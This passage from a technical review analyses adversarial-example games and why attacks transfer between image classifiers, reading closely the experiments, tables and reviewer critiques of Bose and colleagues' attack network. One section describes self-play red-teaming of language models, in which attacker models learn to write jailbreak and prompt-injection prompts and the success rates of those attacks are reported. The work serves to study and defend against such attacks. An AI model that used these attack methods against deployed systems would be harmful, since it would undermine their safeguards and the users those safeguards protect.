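| 0.3 | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.4 | 36.4% | 89.7% |

The penalty made little difference until the budget reached 0.4, where it prevented more than half of the errors. On CIFAR-10 the two procedures performed about equally well, so the gap may be specific to MNIST at a large budget.

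The maximin version comes closest to what a no-box attacker wants. But Hamm and Mehra were mainly interested in defence, and they called its order of moves unrealistic because it assumes that the defender knows the attack. They did not test its attack network on classifiers that were not part of the training.

### Best responses that never settle

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) show in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that the circling can happen even with linear classifiers and exact best responses. It therefore does not require complex neural networks or gradient steps that are too small or too large.

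The one-pixel classifier with a budget of 1.5 already has this problem. When the attacker uses the whole budget against a positive weight, a negative weight becomes the classifier's best choice. The attacker then shifts the pixel the other way, and a positive weight is best again. The players can repeat this forever, even though the smaller shift of 0.6 and a weight of zero form an equilibrium.

Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for many features at once. They assume the features are independent given the label and have opposite means for the two labels. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker's budget is at least as large as the feature's mean, because the attacker can then push the mean to zero or beyond. In each round of best responses, a nonzero weight on such a feature either becomes zero or changes sign. If there are enough non-robust features and the training objective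 penalises large weights strongly enough, the weights never converge.

The same game has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria have the same classifier, which gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. The equilibrium attack moves the mean of each non-robust feature to exactly zero, even when the budget allows a larger shift. A larger shift would do the same damage to this classifier, but a new classifier could learn to use the resulting nonzero means.

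In one experiment by Balcan and colleagues, one robust feature agreed with the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features were individually weak but very informative together. When the classifier and attacker took turns playing their best responses, the resulting classifier had 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Balcan and colleagues then substituted the formula for the attacker's best response into the loss and minimised the result directly. This classifier had 70% accuracy both on clean data and under attack, which is the most the single robust feature allows.

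On MNIST, with a linear classifier for telling 0s from 1s, the direct method reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds and the alternating method about 20%. The difference depended on how far the classifier moved in each round. With one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the alternating method's accuracy under attack by 10 points, and three steps lowered it by almost 20. Balcan and colleagues found the one-step result surprising, but when the attack is exact, one small step for the classifier is already a step downhill on the worst-case loss, which the direct method minimises. Further steps overfit the classifier to an attack that is about to change.

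This supports taking many attacker steps per classifier update, at least for making the classifier robust. The support is only indirect, because Balcan and colleagues have a formula for the best attack on a linear classifier, while 20 gradient steps on an attack network may fall well short of the best attack on f_c.

An attacker can do better by mixing its past strategies than by using only its latest one. In the texture-and-colour game, alternating best responses cycle through all four cells, so the attacker disturbs texture half the time and colour half the time. Mixing the two in these proportions guarantees an error rate of 40%, halfway between the rates guaranteed by the best fixed choice and the optimal mixture. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that, in zero-sum games with finitely many choices, the average frequencies approach an equilibrium if each player responds to the opponent's whole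 record of past choices. The attack in Bose and colleagues uses only the trained network, not an average over earlier versions, so Robinson's result does not support it.

### What the trained classifier is worth

The game also produces a classifier that has trained against the attack network throughout. This classifier may seem a natural defence, and Bose and colleagues name robust training as a direction for future work.

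Hamm and Mehra's results on MNIST are encouraging. Their minimax classifier was trained only against attack networks, but its error rate against gradient-sign attacks was between 5.8% and 11.6%, depending on the budget. On CIFAR-10, the minimax classifier was barely better than an ordinary classifier. The table gives error rates at the smallest and largest budgets they tried, with pixel values again ranging from −1 to 1. Without any attack, the ordinary classifier had an error rate of 22.2%.

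| Classifier trained against | Gradient-sign attack, budget 0.05 | Attack network, budget 0.05 | Gradient-sign attack, budget 0.08 | Attack network, budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% | 68.5% |
| Attack network | 73.1% | 23.9% | 77.5% | 26.6% |
| Gradient-sign attack | 48.1% | 34.3% | 46.2% | 60.7% |

On CIFAR-10, training against the attack network brought errors under that attack almost down to the clean level, but a one-step gradient attack still succeeded nearly as often as before. This can happen even at an equilibrium, because the inequality L(f*, g) ≤ v covers only the attacks that g can produce. The attack network computes each perturbation from the outputs of 300 units and then enforces the budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, about four times as many as an MNIST image has pixels, so the network can express a smaller share of the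 possible perturbations on CIFAR-10. That may explain why robustness carried over on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

Hamm and Mehra suggest training against the strongest of several kinds of attack at every step, but leave this to future work because of the computation it requires. Bose and colleagues partly do this by adding PGD examples when training f_c. For a no-box attacker, though, what matters is whether training against f_c has made g effective against other classifiers, and it matters little whether f_c withstands attacks that g could never produce.

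### Self-play between language models

Language-model developers now use the same kind of contest for safety training. An attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model misbehave, and the defender learns to respond safely. Both improve through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The attacker has no pixel budget, and a judge model usually replaces the correct label.

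In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds to it. The defender earns points for harmless responses, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the negative of that score. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

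Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt, where "safely" means that the reward model gives the response a score of at least zero. A refusal scores zero, so the defender could get zero by refusing every prompt, and its equilibrium score must be at least that high. If its response to some prompt scored below zero, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average below zero, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In actual training, they also add rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the intent of the original request, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

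Training against a changing opponent helped. On one set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B, a language model from Alibaba. Training the defender on a fixed collection of attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. Liu and colleagues also tested three automated attack methods not used in training. Self-play reduced their success by 31.3% on average across three sizes of Qwen model. The most successful method still worked in 62% to 80% of cases, down from 76% to 88%. As with the image classifiers, the defender gained more resistance to the kind of attack it had trained against than to other kinds, though here some of the resistance clearly carried over.

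Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) alternated between updating an attacker and a defender, but the attacker's variety still tended to collapse. They attribute this to their reinforcement-learning algorithm, so a changing opponent is apparently not enough to keep attacks varied.

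Researchers disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one model as both attacker and defender, and gives the two roles complementary rewards to stabilise training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that a zero-sum attacker can win just by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. They also train two separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is not a safe defender.

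Paulus and colleagues derive a unique equilibrium for their game by treating the defender's best reply to each prompt as independent of the attacker's strategy. This works if the defender can tell from the prompt whether the original request was harmful. If the attacker could turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt, the best reply would depend on how often each occurs. Their judge rejects rewrites that change the request's meaning, which limits such cases but may not remove them. Like Proposition 1, the argument does not account for the limits of a fixed architecture.

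An attacker that faces only one defender may still learn that defender's quirks. OpenAI's GPT-Red trains against a varied population of defenders that are all learning at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe this training run as the largest documented for language-model safety. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, where text from an untrusted source contains instructions for the model. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that succeeds, and each defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red also succeeds against defenders outside its training, and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Training against many defenders is closer to attacking a whole class than training against a single f_c, but GPT-Red is not a no-box attacker, because it can query the model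 it is attacking and revise its attempt before submitting it.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) pairs attackers and defenders from different stages of training, as Hamm and Mehra did with their 80 rounds, but uses language-model agents. Attack success rose with later attackers against every defender and fell with later defenders against every attacker. The first attacker succeeded in 55.8% of attempts against the original defender, and the last attacker in 92.6%. Against the last defender, the last attacker succeeded in 49.8%. No stage undid the progress of an earlier one, whereas the second retraining on MNIST had. The improved attacker also did better against models it had not trained with.

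## What the original experiments showed

Bose and colleagues tested their attack network on classifiers it had not trained against. In the first experiment, the attacker knew the target's architecture but did not have its training data. In the second, it had the training data but did not know the architecture. In the third, the targets had gone through adversarial training. All three experiments used MNIST or CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03125 for CIFAR-10.

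The comparison attacks were the four improved gradient searches: momentum, input diversity, the translation-invariant attack and the skip-gradient method. Each search ran for 100 steps per image, often five to ten times as many as in the paper that introduced it, because Bose and colleagues found that more steps helped most searches on these datasets. They kept most of the other settings from the original papers. They also combined methods, so their input-diversity attack includes momentum, and their translation-invariant attack includes momentum, input diversity and a blur.

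### Known architecture, different training data

Bose and colleagues randomly split each dataset into parts of 10,000 images and trained a classifier on each part. They used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Every attacker prepared its attack with the classifier from one part and tried it on the classifiers from the other parts, using new images. The table gives success rates averaged over all choices of source and target classifier.

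| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 87.5% | 56.8% |
| Input diversity | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation-invariant | 85.4% | 9.1% |
| Skip-gradient | not applicable | 60.5% |
| Attack network | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The attack network tied with input diversity on MNIST and beat it by three points on CIFAR-10, a small but statistically significant lead. This experiment fits the theory best because the target belongs to the class the attack network trained against.

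The translation-invariant attack's 9.1% on CIFAR-10 is a poor measure of the method. The attack differs from the input-diversity attack only by its blur, so the blur accounts for the 75-point gap between them. The blur was designed for ImageNet photographs, which are about nine times as wide as a CIFAR-10 picture. A shift of 10 pixels is minor in such a photograph but covers almost a third of the width of a 32-pixel picture. Input diversity is therefore the relevant comparison on ordinary targets.

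In a further test, the attackers also had the target's full training data. Simpler attacks then reached 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and the attack network 98.5%. An attacker with that much information has no need of the game. (In the next experiment, which also shared the training data, the best search from one ResNet-18 to another reached only 90.2%, so these figures seem to depend a good deal on details of the set-up.)

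### Unknown architecture

In the second experiment, Bose and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of five architectures. They prepared each attack using a source classifier of one architecture and tested it on all five. The table gives error rates for the attack network and for input diversity, the best of the searches in every case.

| Source | Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 |
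|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean images | 11.2% | 13.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 9.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Input diversity | 77.4% | 90.2% | 74.0% | 87.1% | 85.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Attack network | 93.8% | 97.1% | 80.2% | 93.1% | 88.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | Input diversity | 61.1% | 69.1% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 71.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Attack network | 93.7% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| VGG-16 | Input diversity | 65.1% | 64.5% | 58.8% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
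| VGG-16 | Attack network | 97.5% | 96.1% | 85.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |

The attack network outperformed earlier approaches in all 15 comparisons, by 2.6 to 32.6 points.

Much of the variation in the attack network's lead comes from the searches. Averaged over the five targets, the attack network's error rate was 90.5% with ResNet-18 as the source, 92.4% with DenseNet-121 and 92.5% with VGG-16. Input diversity averaged 82.9%, 68.2% and 62.7% with the same sources. An attacker can choose the source, and can find the best one without touching the target by training a few more classifiers and attacking those. With the best source for each method, the attack network still leads clearly, by about 10 points, compared with about 30 when both methods use VGG-16.

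With VGG-16 as the source, input diversity fooled another VGG-16 trained on the same data on only 65.1% of images, and its success rate on other architectures was between 58.8% and 64.5%. New weights alone were apparently enough to make the attack fail on about a third of the images, and changing the architecture as well made little further difference. The attack network had much higher success rates in both cases.

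The guarantee does not imply any of these cross-architecture results. If the representative classifier f_c is always a ResNet-18, the guarantee covers only the ResNet-18 class, not VGG-16. The theory therefore applies to the experiment in which the attack network led by three points or not at all, but not to the one in which it had its biggest leads.

The first version of the paper also had results with Wide ResNet as the source, which were much less even. The attack network reached only 40.8% on VGG-16. A revised attack raised this to 86.2% but did worse on Wide ResNet itself. The final table leaves out Wide ResNet as a source. These results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how the training goes. The published margins of error do not capture this because they measure how much the error rate varies between target classifiers. An attacker would also want to know how much it varies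 each time the attack network is retrained from scratch.

### Targets trained to resist attacks

The third experiment used two kinds of hardened target. In ensemble adversarial training, a classifier trains on adversarial examples made in advance using other, fixed networks. Bose and colleagues trained four such classifiers for each dataset. The other two targets were classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples and published as a challenge. The table compares the attack network with the search that did best on each target.

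| Target | Clean images | Best search | Attack network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A, ensemble | 0.8% | 43.4% | 65.0% |
| MNIST, network B, ensemble | 0.7% | 22.8% | 50.0% |
| MNIST, network C, ensemble | 0.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MNIST, network D, ensemble | 1.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ensemble | 16.8% | 33.1% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, ensemble | 12.8% | 28.8% | 49.9% |
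| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121, ensemble | 21.5% | 31.3% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception v3, ensemble | 14.8% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

The attack network outperformed the other attacks on all ten targets. Ensemble training protected classifiers only partially, but PGD-trained classifiers resisted the attack well. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies 12.9% of clean images, and the attack raised its error rate by less than nine percentage points. Mądry and colleagues had themselves raised the error rate of such a network to nearly 36% with transferred attacks.

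Bose and colleagues point out that their version of the challenge is harder because their source models are not robust. That is true of the surrogates they used for the searches, but the description fits f_c less well because f_c trains on attacked images throughout the game.

The evidence in this table is thinner than in the other two because the computing budget allowed only one hardened target per architecture. The main text describes averaging the random attacks over five runs, but the appendix explains that repeated runs required too much computation. The five runs were probably five sets of perturbations drawn from a single trained network, so the average again leaves out the variation between training runs.

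### How the headline gains are computed

In the published abstract, Bose and colleagues report "an average relative improvement" of 29.9% on undefended models and 47.2% on robust ones. Neither number is a difference in percentage points.

The first figure comes from dividing the error rate the attack network causes on each target by the rate the best search causes. From ResNet-18 to VGG-16, for example, the rates are 93.8% and 77.4%, which is a relative gain of 21% but a difference of 16.4 points. The five gains with ResNet-18 as the source average 9.4%, including those on ResNet-18 targets, where the architecture did not change. The paper gives averages of 36.2% with DenseNet-121 as the source and 44.0% with VGG-16, and the mean across the three sources is 29.9%.

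The VGG-16 figure seems to be an error. The table entries give 47.5%, which would raise the overall average to 31.0%. Another version of the abstract has 27.5%. These discrepancies do not affect the overall result much. The average lead over the best search is 20.6 percentage points.

The 47.2% is the average of a 54.1% gain on the robust MNIST targets and a 40.3% gain on the robust CIFAR-10 targets. These gains are relative, so a small increase in a low error rate looks large. The increase from 3.1% to 5.9% on the PGD-trained MNIST classifier is a 90% gain, while the increase from 84.4% to 86.7% on network D is only a 3% gain, though the two increases differ by just half a percentage point. In absolute terms, the attack network's average lead is 12 percentage points on each dataset.

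The 40% average gain on the robust CIFAR-10 targets comes from error rates that include images the targets get wrong without an attack. Subtracting these errors first raises the average gain to about 95%, because the attack network added roughly twice as many errors as the best search on four of the five targets. One could fairly describe the same results as a lead of 12 points, a 40% improvement, or nearly a doubling, so the error rates themselves are a better guide than any of the averages.

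### Whether the game caused the gain

The experiments compare a complete system with a set of searches, and the two sides differ in several ways at once.

One difference is that the searches prepare their attacks on a fixed surrogate with ordinary training, while the attack network trains against f_c. Giving f_c extra adversarial training made the network's attacks more effective, so some of the gain probably comes from attacking a robust classifier, which a search could also do.

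A search also works on one image at a time, while the attack network has to find changes that work across thousands. As with the earlier designs, this may help an attack transfer even if the network trains against a frozen classifier.

The attack network also trains against many versions of f_c, because the weights of f_c change during the game. An attacker could get a similar effect without the game by training several classifiers in advance and attacking them all. The version of Bose and colleagues' paper that the reviewers read also used a pre-trained classifier, which stayed fixed while the two networks trained, to give the attack network prior knowledge of the target. One reviewer could find neither this classifier's architecture nor a test of how much it contributed.

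An ablation, which removes or replaces one component at a time, would separate these explanations. The table lays out the combinations for one target.

| Classifier used to prepare the attack | Search for each image | Attack network |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed classifier, ordinary training | Reported | Missing |
| One fixed classifier, adversarial training | Missing | Missing |
| Several fixed classifiers | Missing | Missing |
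| f_c, trained in the game | Missing | Reported |

The most useful missing result is probably for an attack network trained against one fixed, adversarially trained classifier. If it reached about 87% on ResNet-18 in the first experiment, the opponent's continued training would have added nothing, and the game would be a compute-intensive way to obtain a robust surrogate. If it fell back to 60%, most of the improvement would have come from the game. The search against the final f_c would also be informative and would take little extra compute, since f_c already exists when training ends. If input diversity did much better on f_c than on an ordinary surrogate, the game would have produced a good surrogate, and the attack network might be unnecessary.

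The attack network won on CIFAR-10 even though, if its output layer works as Bose and colleagues describe, it cannot use the whole budget on mid-grey pixels. This makes it unlikely that the gain comes from a difference in how the two sides use their budgets, but does not help to choose between the other explanations.

### What the reviewers doubted

The NeurIPS reviewers of Bose and colleagues' paper were mostly unimpressed by the experiments. One saw no advantage over traditional transfer attacks in any of the three parts and, after the authors replied, still objected that the method failed to beat the comparisons in a considerable number of cases. Another singled out the poor results with Wide ResNet as the source model. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the case for and against the paper, also wrote that the experiments did not always demonstrate the method's usefulness. The attack network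 leads or ties throughout the published tables, which answers part of this criticism, but this is partly because the tables leave out the source model that had given the most trouble.

The second reviewer also said the method takes a lot of computation and is "unnecessarily complicated", and suggested a greedy alternative: train several models and prepare an adversarial example that works on all of them. This is the strongest experimental objection. The attacker trains only once, so the computation alone is not decisive, but it matters if a simpler attack would work as well. The paper does not compare its method with a search on several trained classifiers, although this would have been easy because Bose and colleagues had already trained ten classifiers of each architecture.

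The same reviewer thought that access to data from the target's own distribution was a strong assumption. On MNIST, where many networks reach 99% accuracy, having the data is nearly as good as having the model. The first experiment only partly answers this objection, because the attacker and the target had different images but both sets were random samples of the same dataset. An attacker who collected images elsewhere might do considerably worse.

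A third reviewer asked for tests on ImageNet, a common benchmark in the field. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up is a major challenge because training two opposing networks is known to be difficult. Leaving out ImageNet also affects the comparison with the four searches, which had all worked well on ImageNet but ran on tiny images with mostly inherited settings in these experiments. The results don't show whether the attack network would keep its lead on larger images.

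Some of the other requests would have added less. The ImageNet reviewer also wanted to see one attack tried on the same network at several consecutive points in its training, but those copies would be far more alike than the separately trained networks that the paper does test. The same reviewer wondered whether the method could handle defences that block gradients. The method needs gradients only from f_c, so one could at least try the finished attack on such a target. Another reviewer complained that none of the robust targets had a proof of robustness. A provable limit on a target's error rate would have helped in judging the guarantee, but it would not have changed how credible the measured error rates are.

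### Measured error rates and the guarantee

No attack can guarantee an error rate above about 44% against a class of classifiers that includes the best ResNet-18 on the RobustBench leaderboard. The attack network caused error rates of 87.0% on ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on different data and 97.1% on those trained on the same data. The game could therefore guarantee at most about half of the error rate measured on these targets.

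An attack's guaranteed error rate across a class of classifiers can be low if the class includes a hardened one. The attack on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier produced a 21.6% error rate, so it can guarantee at most 21.6% for any class containing that classifier. Of that, 12.9 percentage points are errors the classifier makes without an attack. On MNIST, the corresponding limit is 5.9%.

These limits are consistent with the theorem, which allows a target to do far worse than the best member of its class. But the theorem does not explain why nearly all ordinary classifiers do so badly under the same attack, including those with architectures that f_c never had. The explanation must be something that ordinarily trained classifiers have in common.

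## Why an attack on one classifier works on another

In papers published between 2017 and 2019, researchers tried to explain transfer by the training data, the position of the decision boundaries and the gradients that attackers follow. A linear example with two features helps show how these explanations fit together.

### Two features and three classifiers

Suppose each input has two features and a label y of +1 or −1. The first feature averages y with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1y with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise is bell-shaped and independent between the two features. The second feature covers a much smaller range but predicts the label better, because its average is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first feature.

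The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. This hardly matters for the first feature, but it can move the second from 0.1 to −0.1, which is typical of the other label. The second feature predicts the label well, but it is fragile because the attacker can reverse what it indicates.

The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. Classifiers trained on separate samples all end up near these values. In the table, classifier A has these weights, B has made-up weights that another sample might produce, and C ignores the second feature. The attack uses A's weights to shift both features by 0.2 towards the wrong label.

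| Classifier | Weights | Errors on clean data | Errors under the attack on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 40 | 1.3% | 92.4% |
| B | 1.1 and 37 | 1.3% | 90.5% |
| C | 1 and 0 | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The attack transfers to B because the same data led both classifiers to rely on the second feature. The attack barely affects C, but C makes about twelve times as many errors on clean data. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy on clean data, so it does not favor C.

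### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers are in the same position as A and B. They define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), and its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made y·f(x) as low as the budget allows. In the example, the attack lowers the first feature's usefulness from 0.71 to 0.57 and the second's from 0.89 to −0.89.

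To test whether real images contain such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They assigned each class a fixed wrong label, perturbed every image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label, and stored the image with the wrong label. A new classifier trained only on this set correctly labelled 43.7% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. The same experiment on Restricted ImageNet gave 64.4%. If the new classifier had learned only what people can see in the pictures, it would have given the wrong label to nearly every test image. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the correct label on real images.

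With randomly chosen wrong labels, accuracy rose to 63.3% and 87.9%. This result is slightly weaker evidence, because visible features can explain a small part of the accuracy.

The evidence about transfer comes from a further experiment, in which five architectures were trained on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The theory predicts this, but a correlation across five architectures cannot establish how much of the transfer comes from shared features.

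Fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a new classifier cannot learn anything useful about real images from them. This finding fits the theory's account of transfer.

### Directions in common

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had earlier measured how many vulnerable directions two classifiers share. Suppose that moving along the gradient g raises the loss enough to cause an error after using only a fraction α of the budget. To a linear approximation, any other direction also works if the cosine of its angle to g is at least α. The largest possible number of such directions at right angles to each other is

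k = 1/α², rounded down,

or the number of pixels if that is smaller. If a fifth of the budget is enough along the gradient, there are 25 such directions.

They counted these directions on MNIST for one pair of fully connected networks and one pair of convolutional networks. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18. The last two columns give the success of random perturbations drawn from the space these directions span.

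| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random success on source | Random success on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The often-repeated figure of 25 shared dimensions applies only to the fully connected pair. It also depends on the budget, since doubling it halves α and quadruples k. The convolutional networks, the kind Bose and colleagues attacked, shared only about two dimensions.

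Tramèr and colleagues also found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together. For two fully connected networks, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away from a typical image in the adversarial direction, and the target network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the source's. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap between the boundaries to 0.63, which was still too small to stop the attack.

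Another of their attacks used no classifier. It moved each digit along the difference between the average image of its own class and that of another. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, as in *Adversarial Example Games*, the attack reduced accuracy on all ten digits to 2% for a linear classifier and 66% for a convolutional network. This supports Bose and colleagues' view that a good attack depends mainly on the statistics of the dataset, though simple averages are not enough against convolutional networks.

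An attack on one classifier can fail on another even when both see the same pixels. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Only the quadratic classifier could use the product of the two pixels, which predicts the label perfectly. Both classifiers were still easy to attack, but the attack on one no longer worked on the other because, as with classifier C, the target relied on different features.

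The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists similar learned knowledge and overlapping subspaces as separate reasons for transfer. They may be the same reason, since classifiers that learn the same fragile feature will be vulnerable in the same direction. Direct evidence of a small shared subspace on larger images is still limited. *PubDef* (2023) analysed 264 adversarial examples for each of three CIFAR-10 images and found some evidence that attacks prepared on robust classifiers vary along only a few directions.

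### Aligned gradients and simple surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula for the damage a transferred attack does. If the loss is roughly linear near the image and the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the target's loss rises by

ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos φ,

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Transfer therefore needs a target that is sensitive to small changes and a surrogate whose gradient points the same way.

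In the two-feature example, the gradients of A and B are almost perfectly aligned, while the cosine between A and C is 0.025. An attack on A with a total length of 0.2 therefore moves the first feature by only 0.005 and shifts C's score by 2.5% of what the best attack of that length could achieve. The attack in the table had a separate limit for each feature and moved both by the full 0.2. This is the best possible attack on C within those limits, but it still fails because a shift of 0.2 is small for the first feature.

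Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of 8s and 9s from MNIST and on Android malware. They trained each type of classifier with weak and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights and makes the classifier simpler. On the digits, attacks from simpler surrogates transferred better, even when the surrogate had a fifth as much training data. They attribute this to the irregular loss surfaces of complex surrogates, whose peaks move when the training sample changes. An attack that reaches a peak on such a surrogate may therefore miss the target's peaks.

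This supports the overfitting explanation for why the one-step attack transferred better to Inception v4 than the iterated one. But their neural networks had only two hidden layers, so the advice to use a simple surrogate may not hold for modern architectures. A high cosine also doesn't explain why the gradients agree, though shared features could.

### Shared patterns, different internal codes

Classifiers that respond to the same patterns may still represent them differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared ordinary attacks on the pixels with attacks that directly change a network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes between input and output. Both kinds succeeded against the network they targeted. The pixel attacks could transfer to other image classifiers, but the internal ones hardly transferred at all, and preparing them on more networks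 did not seem to help. The only partial exception was the first layer, where representations have had little opportunity to diverge.

The paper explains this with a bound on the strength of transfer, R, between representations with H dimensions:

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

The same bound applies to the cosine between two random directions. With 513 dimensions, the probability of a cosine of 0.2 or more is below one in 10,000. So two networks can react to the same pattern in the pixels while encoding it in unrelated ways. This result supports explanations based on the data over any that require networks to have matching internals, but it doesn't show that the shared patterns are the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

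### Slightly robust surrogates

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that adversarially trained networks are poor surrogates only when they are very robust. If fragile features explain transfer, a surrogate that has learned to ignore them should be a poor one. The surrogates were ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with Euclidean budgets from 0 to 5. The experiments attacked 1,000 images using a search that combined momentum, input diversity and translation invariance. The attack budget was 16/255 per pixel, and an attack succeeded if the target gave one particular wrong label. The table gives success rates on ordinary targets. The last two targets are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

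| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained at 0.1 | Surrogate trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A Euclidean budget of 0.1, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness step, yet it nearly doubled success on VGG-16. As the surrogate became still more robust, success on convolutional targets fell again. Springer and colleagues suggest this is because a very robust surrogate ignores many of the features that ordinary targets use. Against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising with the surrogate's robustness.

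Springer and colleagues also altered images so that the surrogate's last hidden layer responded as it would to a different picture, then checked whether the target's did too. The average cosine similarity in VGG-16 was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with the surrogate trained at 0.1, and 0.33 again with the one trained at 5. They conclude that ordinary networks may share only a few very vulnerable features, which considerably revises the claim that any two models learn similar features. On CIFAR-10, however, the similarity was 0.74 with an ordinary surrogate and never exceeded 0.75, so the revision seems to apply mainly to ImageNet.

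*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), by the same three researchers, argues that robust and fragile features are entangled, so a perturbation that looks like noise can still be related to the visible content of an image. If so, a slightly robust surrogate could expose weaknesses in ordinary networks even if it doesn't rely on exactly the same features as they do.

### "Defense That Attacks"

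In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 convolutional and transformer architectures on ImageNet and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. They report that attacks built on the adversarially trained classifiers transfer better to other classifiers, and warn that hardening individual models could make the whole population easier to attack.

The transfer test covers only some of these models. Four small architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) served as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The attack combined momentum with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the original. The table gives average accuracy on 2,000 images, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

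| Targets | Clean images | Attack from ordinary surrogates | Attack from robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

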